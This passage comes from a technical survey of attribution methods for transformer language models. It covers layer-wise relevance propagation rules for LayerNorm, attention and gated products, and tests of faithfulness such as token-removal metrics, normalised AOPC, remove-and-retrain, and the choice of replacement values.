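Relevance is LRP's name for the score that it passes backward. At a linear layer, each input gets a share of an output's relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k z_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

where $z_i$ is an input and $w_{ij}$ the weight connecting it to output $j$. If a neuron's input is $4 + 2 - 1 = 5$ and it has relevance 10, the three contributors receive 8, 4 and −2. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero.) In a purely linear network these scores equal those from occlusion, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*.

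Transformers need extra rules. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived two of them by treating input times gradient as a form of LRP and looking for the places where relevance fails to add up. LayerNorm turned out to be the worst. If $x$ is its input and $y$ its output, input times gradient gives

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

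where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon$ at 0.00001, only one part in 100,000 of the total relevance survives. The reason is that LayerNorm cancels changes of scale. Doubling its whole input leaves its output almost unchanged, so the gradient registers almost no effect from the input as a whole.

Attention heads also break conservation, because a token affects a head's output both through the content it supplies and through the attention weight it receives. When the two are correlated, as they usually are, the relevance going in doesn't match the relevance coming out.

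Ali and colleagues fix both problems by treating the normalisation factor and the attention weights as constants and applying the ordinary linear rule. Queries then get no relevance. This is easy to program because standard software lets a user mark a value as constant during the backward pass. Marking the right values and then running input times gradient produces the LRP scores, so the user doesn't have to code the rules. Arras and colleagues fully prove this equivalence and extend it to the rules that AttnLRP uses.

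The table gives the rules in common use.

| Step | Treatment in the backward pass | Where the relevance goes |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | freeze the normalisation factor | to the inputs, in proportion to their contributions |
| Activation function | freeze the ratio of output to input | all of it to the neuron's input |
| Attention, frozen | freeze the attention weights | to the values only |
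| Attention, AttnLRP | halve the gradient and use the ordinary softmax gradient | half to the values, the rest towards queries and keys |
| Product of two activations | halve the gradient | half to each factor |

### Products count twice

The last row deals with a problem that freezing alone doesn't solve. In a gated MLP, each neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on the same stream. Freezing the activation function's curve still leaves a product of two linear functions, and input times gradient counts that product twice.

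Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. An activation $X = 3$ feeds both a query and a key, with weights 4 and 5. The query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero would make the product zero, so the true change is 180. The gradient of the product with respect to $X$ is

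$$4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5 = 120$$

and multiplying by $X = 3$ gives 360, twice the right answer. The first term measures the effect of $X$ through the query with the key held fixed, and the second does the reverse, so each claims the full 180. Halving the gradient corrects it.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for gated MLPs. When the activation function's curve is held constant, scaling the block's input by some factor scales its output by the square of that factor. By Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, input times gradient then equals exactly twice the output. Without the half-rule, each gated MLP on a path would therefore double the path's score, and a path through ten of them would be counted 1,024 times.

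Halving the gradient is exact only for complete removal, though. In the example, the product is $20X^2$. If the counterfactual value of $X$ is 2.5 instead of 0, the true change is 55, but the plain gradient gives an estimate of 60 and the halved gradient gives 30. At a counterfactual value of 1, the true change is 160, and the estimates are 240 and 120. Averaging the gradients at the two ends, as in the cruder alternative to EAP-IG, gives the right answer in all these cases.

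Edin and colleagues point out that halving underestimates a component's effect when its output feeds mainly into the query and barely affects the key, because that effect isn't counted twice. They call the halving rule an oversimplification but keep it because it improves their results.

Relevance patching, or RelP, puts these rules to work on components. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take the attribution patching formula and replace the gradient with the coefficient $\rho$ that LRP assigns to the component:

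$$(a - a')^\top \rho$$

The activations $a$ and $a'$ are the same as before, and so is the number of passes.

"RelP" refers to two somewhat different methods. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the normalisation and activation rules, plus the half-rule in models with gates, but no special rule for attention, so the ordinary gradient flows through the softmax. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method independently and adopted the name, freeze the attention weights. A head that changes where other heads attend can therefore get credit for that role under the original version but not under Arora and colleagues' version.

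### Credit for steering attention

AttnLRP is the best-known attempt to give the control pathways their share. At the point where a head multiplies attention weights by values, it sends half the relevance to each. The weights' half then has to pass back through the softmax. If $s_j$ is the attention score for position $j$ and $p_j$ the resulting weight, the rule is

$$R(s_j) = s_j\left(R(p_j) - p_j \sum_k R(p_k)\right)$$

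Relevance that reaches the attention scores divides equally between the query and the key. Arras and colleagues show that the softmax rule is input times gradient applied to the softmax step alone.

The formula doesn't conserve relevance. If a head gives two positions equal scores, and hence equal weights, the formula assigns them amounts that sum to zero, however much relevance came in. Arras and colleagues defend this by pointing out that softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. In that respect it behaves like a layer with a bias term, which can reasonably absorb some of the relevance.

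You et al. criticize the rule more strongly, arguing that it relies on a local approximation that fails when attention scores are large and similar. In that case the weights look nearly uniform, but removing one input could have a large effect. To test this, they compared AttnLRP with the frozen-attention rule on sentiment classifiers. Freezing agreed better with occlusion, especially when they applied it to the middle and later layers, although AttnLRP tends to do better in tests that remove many tokens together. Occlusion misses redundancy, so agreement with it doesn't prove that freezing is right.

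Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), whose first version had the title "Dual Path Attribution", makes the balance between content and control adjustable. Jantsch and colleagues start from the unembedding vector of the output token and work backward to find, at each layer, the direction in the residual stream that favours that token once the later layers have done their work. They call this the effective target, $t$:

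$$t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = t^{(l+1)} + g_{\text{MLP}}^{(l)}\bigl(t^{(l+1)}\bigr), \qquad t^{(l)} = t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + g_{\text{attn}}^{(l)}\bigl(t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\bigr)$$

The first term on each right-hand side represents the direct route along the residual stream, and $g$ represents the route back through the block. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the effective target at the point where the component writes to the stream.

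Each $g$ is a weighted mix of pathways:

$$g_{\text{MLP}} = \mu_{\text{up}}\, g_{\text{up}} + \mu_{\text{gate}}\, g_{\text{gate}}, \qquad g_{\text{attn}} = \mu_V\, g_V + \mu_Q\, g_Q + \mu_K\, g_K$$

The weights in each mix add up to 1. The content pathways are $g_{\text{up}}$, which freezes the gate, and $g_V$, which freezes the attention weights. The control pathways are $g_{\text{gate}}$, which freezes the content and uses the straight-line replacement for the activation function, and $g_Q$ and $g_K$, which propagate back through the softmax using the same approximation as AttnLRP.

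By default, content and control get half each, with queries and keys getting a quarter each. AttnLRP divides relevance the same way, and the two methods' published formulas otherwise match closely, so they should give nearly the same token scores at this setting. Putting all the weight on content instead gives the frozen-attention rule, with the gates frozen too.

The theory does not determine the right weights. When Jantsch and colleagues varied them on Known 1000, token scores were most faithful with 50% to 70% of the weight on content, while component scores were most faithful with about 20%. They chose 50% as a compromise.

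### Attention self-repair

Propagating scores back through the softmax has another problem, which Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. Suppose a head's attention weights on three positions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values there are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Removing either of the first two attention scores shifts all the weight to the other position, which holds the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing both shifts all the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

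This is the redundancy problem again, inside a single head, and here it defeats gradients too. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the output with respect to attention weight $p_j$. The gradient with respect to the attention score is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{output}}{\partial s_j} = p_j \sum_{k \neq j} p_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Each term compares position $j$ with another position $k$. If the two positions matter equally, $g_j - g_k$ is zero, and if position $k has almost no weight, $p_k$ is close to zero. So when all the positions with substantial weight carry the same information, the gradient is close to zero, and the queries and keys that directed attention to them look unimportant.

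Edin and colleagues searched for such cases among the most influential 1% of attention weights. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients. They found some in every input, and the average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes three changes to backpropagation:

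- It recomputes the attention weights at a higher softmax temperature before taking the gradient. This flattens the weights, so positions with different values count for more and the differences no longer all cancel.
- It freezes the normalisation factor. Ablating a component shrinks the stream, and normalisation then amplifies whatever is left, which is another form of self-repair.
- It halves the gradient wherever two activations multiply: attention weights with values, queries with keys, and the two factors in a gated MLP.

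If the three positions have attention scores of 5, 5 and 0, the third position's weight is about 0.003. GIM uses a temperature of 2, which raises that weight to 0.04 and makes the gradient on each of the other two scores several times larger. The temperature applies only to the backward pass, so the model's output doesn't change.

The temperature step is a heuristic that Edin and colleagues developed by trial. They picked the value of 2 using one model and two datasets, and checked that the resulting gradients come closer to the effect of ablating two scores together. They acknowledge that this joint effect isn't always what a user wants. If an intervention would change only one of two redundant scores, the correct prediction is no effect, but GIM predicts one. When they removed each of GIM's changes in turn, removing the temperature step usually harmed token scores less than removing either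 of the others.

### Decomposition or modified gradient

Edin and colleagues call GIM gradient-based, although its frozen normalisation factor and halved products come from work on LRP. Arora and colleagues also call RelP gradient-based. Jantsch and colleagues call LTP decomposition-based, but they derive each of its pathways by taking a gradient. For backward methods, the label depends mostly on which literature the method grew out of, because input times gradient is the decomposition on a frozen linear model.

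Arras and colleagues make a substantive distinction between gradient methods, which explain how the output would respond to a slight change, and decomposition methods, which explain the output itself. The distinction holds for the plain gradient, but GIM falls somewhere in between. It leaves the slopes of the activation functions unchanged and backpropagates through the softmax with a modified gradient, so its scores don't have to sum to any particular total. GIM is meant to predict the effect of an intervention, whereas LRP divides up a quantity the model has already computed.

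DePass uses a softmax over parts, which isn't linear, so unlike the backward methods' scores, its scores aren't the gradients of any frozen model. The nonlinearity also makes the scores depend on how the user groups the sources. Suppose three tokens contribute 1, 1 and 0 to a neuron. The first two together get 84% of its output, but if the user treats them as a single two-token word, which contributes 2, the word gets 88%. A linear decomposition would give the same total either way.

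### What completeness guarantees

Completeness rules out some mistakes. If the scores add up to the logit, no step has lost relevance overall or counted it twice. Arras and colleagues recommend using this to test the code. With all of a model's bias terms set to zero, LRP scores should sum to the logit, and if they don't, the code has a bug.

Completeness does not determine how credit is divided among the inputs. You et al. show this with the function $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at the values 2, 3 and 4, where the output is 24. A network can compute it as $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ or as $x_1(x_2 x_3)$. In the first version, the half-rule assigns 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the pair $x_1 x_2$, then splits the pair's share equally, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. In the second version, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Both sets are complete, but the top-scoring input differs even though the function is mathematically the same.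 IG gives 8 to each input in both versions. Occlusion gives 24 to each, since setting any input to zero makes the product zero.

You and colleagues call the missing property implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function should get the same explanation. They confirmed the failure in small image classifiers whose attention had no softmax, so the multiplications could be grouped in different ways. A standard head has a softmax between the query-key product and the values, which prevents this regrouping, and they suggest only that similar failures may occur there. A related problem arises with the LTP weights in ordinary transformers. Leaving the softmax aside, any weights that add up to 1 conserve relevance equally well, but different weights give different scores.

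Changing the baseline can also break the property. Arora and colleagues' proof for RelP covers scores measured from zero. When the baseline is a counterfactual prompt, the coefficients still come from the original run, but the real model would have different attention weights and gates on the counterfactual prompt. The scores therefore need not add up to the actual difference between the two outputs.

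Methods that go through the softmax can fall well short of completeness. Jantsch and colleagues measured the gap between the summed token scores and the target logit on 200 examples from Known 1000. As a fraction of the logit, the gap averaged 0.73 for LTP and 1.01 for input times gradient. Scores that summed to zero would give a gap of 1. They attribute LTP's gap to the softmax step and describe the loss as small, roughly 2.3% per layer, but over the 32 layers of a model like Llama-3.1-8B, that adds up to nearly three-quarters of the logit. LTP still does well in their token-removal tests, which depend on the ranking of the tokens and not on the sum of their scores.

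## How token-removal tests measure faithfulness

The usual way to test whether an attribution method's scores are faithful is to remove the highest-scoring token, rerun the model and record the new probability of its original answer, then remove the next token as well, continuing until none are left. Suppose a model reads a text of three tokens and gives its answer a probability of 0.90. Removing tokens in the order ranked by method A lowers the probability to 0.30, then 0.20, then 0.10. Using method B's ranking lowers it to 0.80, then 0.30, then 0.10. Both end at 0.10 because all three tokens are gone, but A's top-ranked token matters much more to the answer than B's.

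### From a ranking to a score

Let $r_k$ be the $k$ highest-scoring tokens in the text $x$, and let $y$ be the model's answer. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability falls when those tokens go, and sufficiency is how far it falls when everything else goes:

$$\text{comp}_k = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r_k), \qquad \text{suff}_k = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r_k)$$

A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the top-ranked tokens, and low sufficiency, because those tokens are enough by themselves to support it. Either score is negative when removing part of the input makes the model more confident.

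Sufficiency and comprehensiveness detect different faults in a ranking. Suppose a passage states the answer twice, and a ranking puts one copy at the top and the other at the bottom. Sufficiency is excellent because the top copy alone preserves the answer, but comprehensiveness stays at zero until both copies are removed.

Both scores also depend on $k$. In the three-token example, A beats B by 0.50 after one removal and by 0.10 after two, and they tie after three. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages over all the steps instead of picking one:

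$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl[p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r_k)\bigr]$$

The falls for A are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, which average 0.70. The falls for B are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.80, which average 0.50. Papers usually call this average "comprehensiveness".

Averaged sufficiency uses the same formula but removes the lowest-scoring tokens first. If B is A in reverse, which these numbers allow, then A's sufficiency equals B's comprehensiveness, 0.50, and B's sufficiency equals A's comprehensiveness, 0.70, so A is better on both measures.

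DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) made these metrics standard with *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the words that support each answer. For a single $k$, they used the average number of tokens that people marked in the dataset. To average over several values of $k$, they borrowed the AOPC from image classification and removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Their formula also counts a step at which no tokens are removed, which always contributes zero. With this extra term, A and B would score 0.525 and 0.375. Their order is the same, but scores from papers with different conventions can't be compared directly.

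The choice of steps has a larger effect on long texts. Suppose one token in a 100-token review alone determines the model's answer, and a ranking puts it tenth. If tokens are removed one at a time until none are left, this ranking gets 91% of the maximum comprehensiveness, because the token is missing at 91 of the 100 steps. With the ERASER percentages it gets 60%, because the token is still present at two of the five steps, 1% and 5%.

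The test records the answer's probability, which depends on the logits of every word in the vocabulary, whereas most decomposition methods explain only the answer's logit. A token that helps the answer by lowering the logits of competing words can therefore affect the test result but get no credit from the method. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in LTP.

### The same test under other names

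Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced deletion and insertion scores in 2018 for work on images. Deletion removes the top-scored parts of the input step by step, and insertion adds them step by step to an empty input. If the curve plots the model's output probability at each step, a good ranking gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

Some papers plot a different measure, for which the meaning of high and low scores is reversed. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) remove 5% of the tokens at a time and record how often the model's prediction flips. Frequent flips indicate a more faithful attribution under deletion and a less faithful one under insertion.

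Jantsch and colleagues call their two scores disruption and recovery. Both measure the probability that remains, so a low disruption score is good, despite the name. Their total score is recovery minus disruption.

Hong and colleagues test DePass with interventions that they call "patch top" and "recover top", and report the change in probability as a fraction of the original:

$$\left|\frac{p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid \tilde{x})}{p(y \mid x)}\right|$$

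where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered prompt. They describe the "recover top" score as retained probability, but the formula gives the change, which is why lower is better. The absolute value is a questionable choice. If removing the top tokens raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.60, the ranking gets the same credit as if the probability had fallen to 0.40, even though the tokens were working against the answer.

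| Score | Tokens that stay | What the number records | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | all but the top | probability lost | higher |
| Sufficiency | only the top | probability lost | lower |
| Deletion | all but the top | probability left | lower |
| Insertion | only the top | probability left | higher |
| Deletion, by flips | all but the top | how often the prediction changes | higher |
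| Insertion, by flips | only the top | how often the prediction changes | lower |
| Disruption (LTP) | all but the top | probability left | lower |
| Recovery (LTP) | only the top | probability left | higher |
| "Patch top" (DePass) | all but the top | relative change in probability | higher |
| "Recover top" (DePass) | only the top | relative change in probability | lower |

The original names are still in use too. Edin and colleagues report comprehensiveness and sufficiency for GIM on seven language models and six datasets.

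### Why raw scores don't compare across models

A comprehensiveness of 0.70 may be close to perfect for one model and mediocre for another. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models, each a weighted sum of four inputs that all equal 1. The first model's weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second's are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both output 1, and in a linear model the weights are the correct attribution scores here, so a method that returns them is perfectly faithful. That method gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.50 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.35 on the second. It scores better on the second model only because that model relies on fewer inputs.

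Interactions between inputs, such as redundancy, have a similar effect. Edin and colleagues compared a model built from redundant pairs of inputs with one that needs both members of each pair. The highest comprehensiveness any ranking could reach was 0.60 for the first model and 0.925 for the second.

The highest achievable score also differs between trained models. The researchers tried every possible order of removal on Yelp reviews of up to 12 words. The highest score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore nearly as good as possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. The researchers found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared raw scores across models, some to argue that a new way of training makes models easier to explain.

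Their remedy is to measure where a score lies between the worst and best that any order of removal achieves on the same model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

If no order of the three tokens in the opening example did better than A or worse than B, A and B would have normalised scores of 1 and 0. A simpler normalisation, dividing by the fall in output when every token is removed, wouldn't solve the problem. The outputs of the two linear models both fall from 1 to 0, so their scores would be unchanged.

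Finding the highest and lowest possible scores means searching over the orders in which tokens can be removed. Twelve tokens have 479 million such orders, although covering every subset takes only 4,096 model runs. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the order one token at a time and keeps only the partial orders with the most extreme scores. Keeping five at each step was enough on most datasets, but news articles from AG News needed 1,000, perhaps because some of their tokens matter only in combination.

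Normalisation changed the faithfulness ranking of models much more than the ranking of methods. The rank correlation between raw and normalised scores was between 0.81 and 0.99 for methods, but as low as 0.25 for models. Normalisation is therefore necessary when comparing the faithfulness of explanations across models, but probably not when comparing several methods on one model.

The search for the upper limit produces an order of tokens with a perfect comprehensiveness score, so the search could itself serve as an attribution method. Edin and colleagues note the objection that these tests may therefore partly measure how closely a method resembles the test. Occlusion, for instance, scores tokens by removing them, and the test also removes tokens to check those scores.

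### Removing tokens in proportion to their scores

AOPC uses only the ranking of tokens by attribution score. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 for two tokens give the same result as scores of 0.99 and 0.01, although the first pair means the tokens matter about equally and the second means one matters far more. Removing whole tokens also produces text unlike anything in training. Zhao and Aletras (2023) try to address both problems in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* by removing part of each token's vector, with the amount set by the token's score.

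Their method needs scores between 0 and 1. To test sufficiency, it keeps each number in a token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and sets the rest to zero. A token with a score of 0.8 therefore keeps about 80% of its embedding. To test comprehensiveness, it keeps each number with a probability of one minus the score. The resulting metrics, soft normalised comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) and soft normalised sufficiency (Soft-NS), come to

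$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\text{removed}})\bigr)}{D}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\text{kept}})\bigr)}{D}$$

where $D$ is the fall in probability when every embedding is zero. Higher is better for both, so Soft-NS runs in the opposite direction to ordinary sufficiency.

To test whether the soft metrics are an improvement, Zhao and Aletras measured how often each metric rated an attribution method's scores as more faithful than random scores for the same text. Soft-NC did so 53% of the time, compared with 39% for the ordinary version, and Soft-NS did so 46% of the time, compared with 35%. Both are improvements, but choosing at random would get 50%. Ties may account for some of the shortfall if they count as failures. The comparison also assumes that the attribution methods are better than random, which isn't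 always true.

A more serious flaw is that a method's scores determine how much text is kept. In the Soft-NS test, the expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores, so a method can improve its Soft-NS by giving every token a higher score. Higher scores also remove more text in the Soft-NC test, which tends to raise Soft-NC too. Huang and Chan demonstrated the problem on IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, using a version of the metrics for generated text that masks whole tokens and compares the model's full output distributions. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. The random scores ranked second out of eight, with a Soft-NS of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for Integrated Gradients. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, ranked first and kept 62 words.

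This undermines comparisons that use the uncorrected metrics, such as the evaluation of Noiser by Ghasemi Madani and colleagues, who add Soft-NC and Soft-NS to get one faithfulness score.

Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the text, $\pi$. It raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

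where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Without the correction, the second method keeps 1.6 tokens on average and the first keeps 1.1. But the second set of scores is just the square root of the first, so at any given $\pi$ the two methods end up with identical scores, as they should. For the comprehensiveness test, $\pi$ is the share removed. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

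With this correction, random scores came last in average sufficiency for both main models tested. In average comprehensiveness on Llama, however, random scores still ranked above attention weights and two perturbation methods. The main cause was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, where every method scored above 1.5, compared with less than 1 on the other four datasets. This version of Soft-NC has no upper limit, so scores can exceed 1 when masking part of the text shifts the output further than masking all of it. Without BoolQ, attention and one of the perturbation methods would have higher averages than random scores. Even after the correction, an average over datasets can therefore depend mostly on one of them.

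Huang and Chan also ran a variant that holds the attention weights at their values from the original prompt, so masking a token changes the content it supplies but not where the model attends. Like the attribution methods that freeze attention, this variant misses tokens that affect the output only by changing where the model attends.

### Comparison with random tokens

A sufficiency or comprehensiveness score means little without knowing what randomly chosen tokens would have achieved. ICE, the test by Basu and Chakraborty, builds this comparison in. It keeps the top 20% of tokens and measures how much of the prediction survives:

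$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its answer on the chosen tokens $r$, the full text $x$ or an empty input $\emptyset$. In their example, a film review scores 0.78 in full, 0.72 with only the chosen words and 0.50 when empty, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 79%. The test then draws 50 random sets of the same number of tokens and calculates retention for each. The win rate is the share of random sets that the method's choice beats. Since the random sets undergo the same kind of removal, some of the damage from unnatural text cancels out.

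The test also gives a p-value, the probability of doing this well by luck:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that retain at least as much}}{50 + 1}$$

Basu and Chakraborty describe a win rate of 46 out of 50 on a single text as strong faithfulness. But its p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value below 0.05 would require at least 49 wins. Averages over a dataset are much more precise. With up to 500 texts per dataset, one win rate of 86% had a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 91%.

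One study tested attention weights and plain gradients on seven models and four English datasets, for a total of 56 combinations. When the test kept the tokens a method ranked highest and deleted the rest, the method did worse than random in 18 combinations, 14 of which involved gradients. Nine of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, which is close to chance, so they may not be worse than random. Others are clear failures, such as gradients for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, with a win rate of 30%. The results also depend on how many tokens the test keeps. For GPT-2 on German text, gradients won 55% of the time with the top 10% of tokens and 42% with the top 50%.

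DeYoung and colleagues reported ERASER results for random scores, averaged over ten runs, and in one case the same kind of failure is visible. On e-SNLI, attention had a sufficiency of 0.58, which is worse than the 0.49 for random scores. Basu and Chakraborty are therefore not quite right to say that ERASER has no random baselines and so can't detect such failures. ICE adds a comparison for each text and a measure of how likely the result is to be luck.

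The near-zero correlation on e-SNLI between faithfulness and agreement with people also comes from this test. For each example, Basu and Chakraborty measured the overlap between the words the method chose and the words people had marked, dividing the number of words in both sets by the number in either. They correlated this overlap with the win rate. Each correlation used between 351 and 493 examples, enough to rule out a true correlation much above 0.1 but not a very weak one.

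This is one dataset of short sentence pairs, but the ERASER results on longer texts show a similar problem. On BoolQ, attention scored 0.53 for agreement with the human labels, while gradients and LIME each scored 0.07, but attention had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three.

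## What replaces a removed token or activation

The value that replaces a removed token or activation can completely change the result of a test. Suppose a component writes 6 into the residual stream on the prompt under study, 5 on average over similar prompts, and 4 on a counterfactual prompt with the opposite answer. Replacing its output with zero changes the stream by 6, using the average changes it by 1, and using the counterfactual value changes it by 2. Zero causes the largest change because it alone removes the part of the output that is the same on every prompt, which is most of it.

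*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) treats the choice of replacement as a choice of task. A researcher should replace activations with zeros if the IOI circuit is meant to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and with averages if the question is only how the model picks the right name.

| Replacement | What a change in the output measures |
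|---|---|
| Deletion | loss of the token, plus the shift in position of everything after it |
| Mask, unknown-word or blank token | loss of the word's identity, plus the model's reaction to the special token |
| Attention mask (other positions can't read the token) | loss of the token, with the text and positions unchanged |
| Zero vector | loss of everything, including what is the same on every prompt |
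| Random noise | loss of the signal, plus the disturbance that the noise causes |
| Dataset mean | loss of what varies between prompts in the dataset |
| Counterfactual activation | loss of what differs between two matched prompts |
| "Optimal" constant, learned to do the least damage to the task | loss of whatever no fixed value could supply |
| Generated text or image content | loss of the original content, plus the effect of the new content |

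### The out-of-distribution objection

An altered input may be unlike the model's training data ("out of distribution"), so the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because it lacks the removed information.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this effect can be for images. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the mean colour reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was still there, so most of the original model's drop in accuracy came from the altered images being unlike those it was trained on.

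ROAR (remove and retrain) replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new model on the result and measures its accuracy. If the ranking is good, the new model should have little to learn from and score poorly. Plain gradients and IG both did worse than random rankings on all three datasets, at every share of pixels removed, although they had appeared to work when tested without retraining.

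But ROAR tests a different model from the one the scores explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, that is weaker evidence that the pixels were uninformative to the original model. Suppose a watermark and an animal's shape each identify the class, and the original model uses only the watermark. A faithful ranking puts the watermark first, but when it is removed, the new model learns to use the shape and accuracy doesn't drop. Hooker and colleagues suggest repeating the test at several levels of removal, since accuracy should fall sharply once the last redundant feature is gone. That would show that the features were redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

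The ROAR paper's demonstration on artificial data has a related problem. Only four of the 16 features carry information about the label, and all 16 contain noise from a common source. The 12 uninformative features are ranked first, which is described as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy falls quickly as these features are removed. With retraining, as in ROAR, it holds steady until all 12 are gone, and this is presented as a success for ROAR. However, the linear model fitted to these data would give weight to the 12 features, because they help it estimate the shared noise and subtract it. ROAR correctly shows that the features aren't needed to predict the label, but a test of faithfulness should measure what the original model uses, and that model does depend on them.

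ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed attribution maps without using the model or the data, so the processing couldn't have added information about how the model produces its output, but ROAR scores often improved. They trace this to a bias towards blurry maps, which also appears in a variant called ROAD.

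### Training the model to expect gaps

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a better argument. They point out that, for a given trained model, replacing the tokens is unambiguously what changed the output. Asking what the model would have done if the altered input had been familiar is asking about a different model.

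Hase and colleagues argue that explanations computed on inputs unlike the training data are "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. People expect attribution scores to reflect what a model learned from its data. On such inputs, the model's output, and therefore any score computed from it, also depends on accidents such as the model's random starting weights. Suppose someone trains a model to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation relies on the model's prediction for the mask token, and nothing in the training data determined that prediction.

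One proposal is to train models on altered inputs from the start. For each example in a training batch, this method adds a copy with the same label but with a random 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, and raised accuracy on altered text by up to 22.9 points.

Training on gaps also changed the faithfulness scores. On BoolQ, Hase and colleagues searched for the most comprehensive explanation by trying random sets of tokens and keeping the best. The average comprehensiveness was 56 points for ordinary models and 32 for models trained on gaps. They attribute the difference to strange inputs, which make it easier to find some set of tokens whose removal sends the model's confidence to an extreme. The ranking of methods can change too. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a method called Anchors had better sufficiency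 than LIME on ordinary models (12 against 20, where lower is better), but worse on models trained on gaps (31 against 27).

These scores describe the newly trained models. Anyone who applies them to a model already in use has to assume that the extra training wouldn't have changed what that model relies on. Hase and colleagues also concede they can't guarantee that the influence of the random starting weights is gone.

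Madsen and colleagues avoid having two models by masking tokens throughout pretraining. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore text in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, is masked. They report average benchmark results within about 10% of those of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Training with masks makes the mask token familiar, but only to models built this way. Even in these models, masking a word doesn't remove all the information about it, because they learn to infer masked words from their neighbours. If "Paris" is masked in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model can probably fill it in. A word the model was using may therefore get a low score because it was easy to guess.

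Hase and colleagues compared five replacements that don't require retraining, using ordinary BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They removed the same random tokens in each case and measured accuracy. Mask tokens and attention masks did best. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse, and zero vectors up to 10.5. Averaging the prediction over words that another language model suggested for the gap did worst, often by more than 10 points. This is odd, since those words should look the most natural. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of how familiar an input is, but a plausible word can also be evidence for the wrong label, so accuracy can fall even on natural text.

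### Filling the gap with natural content

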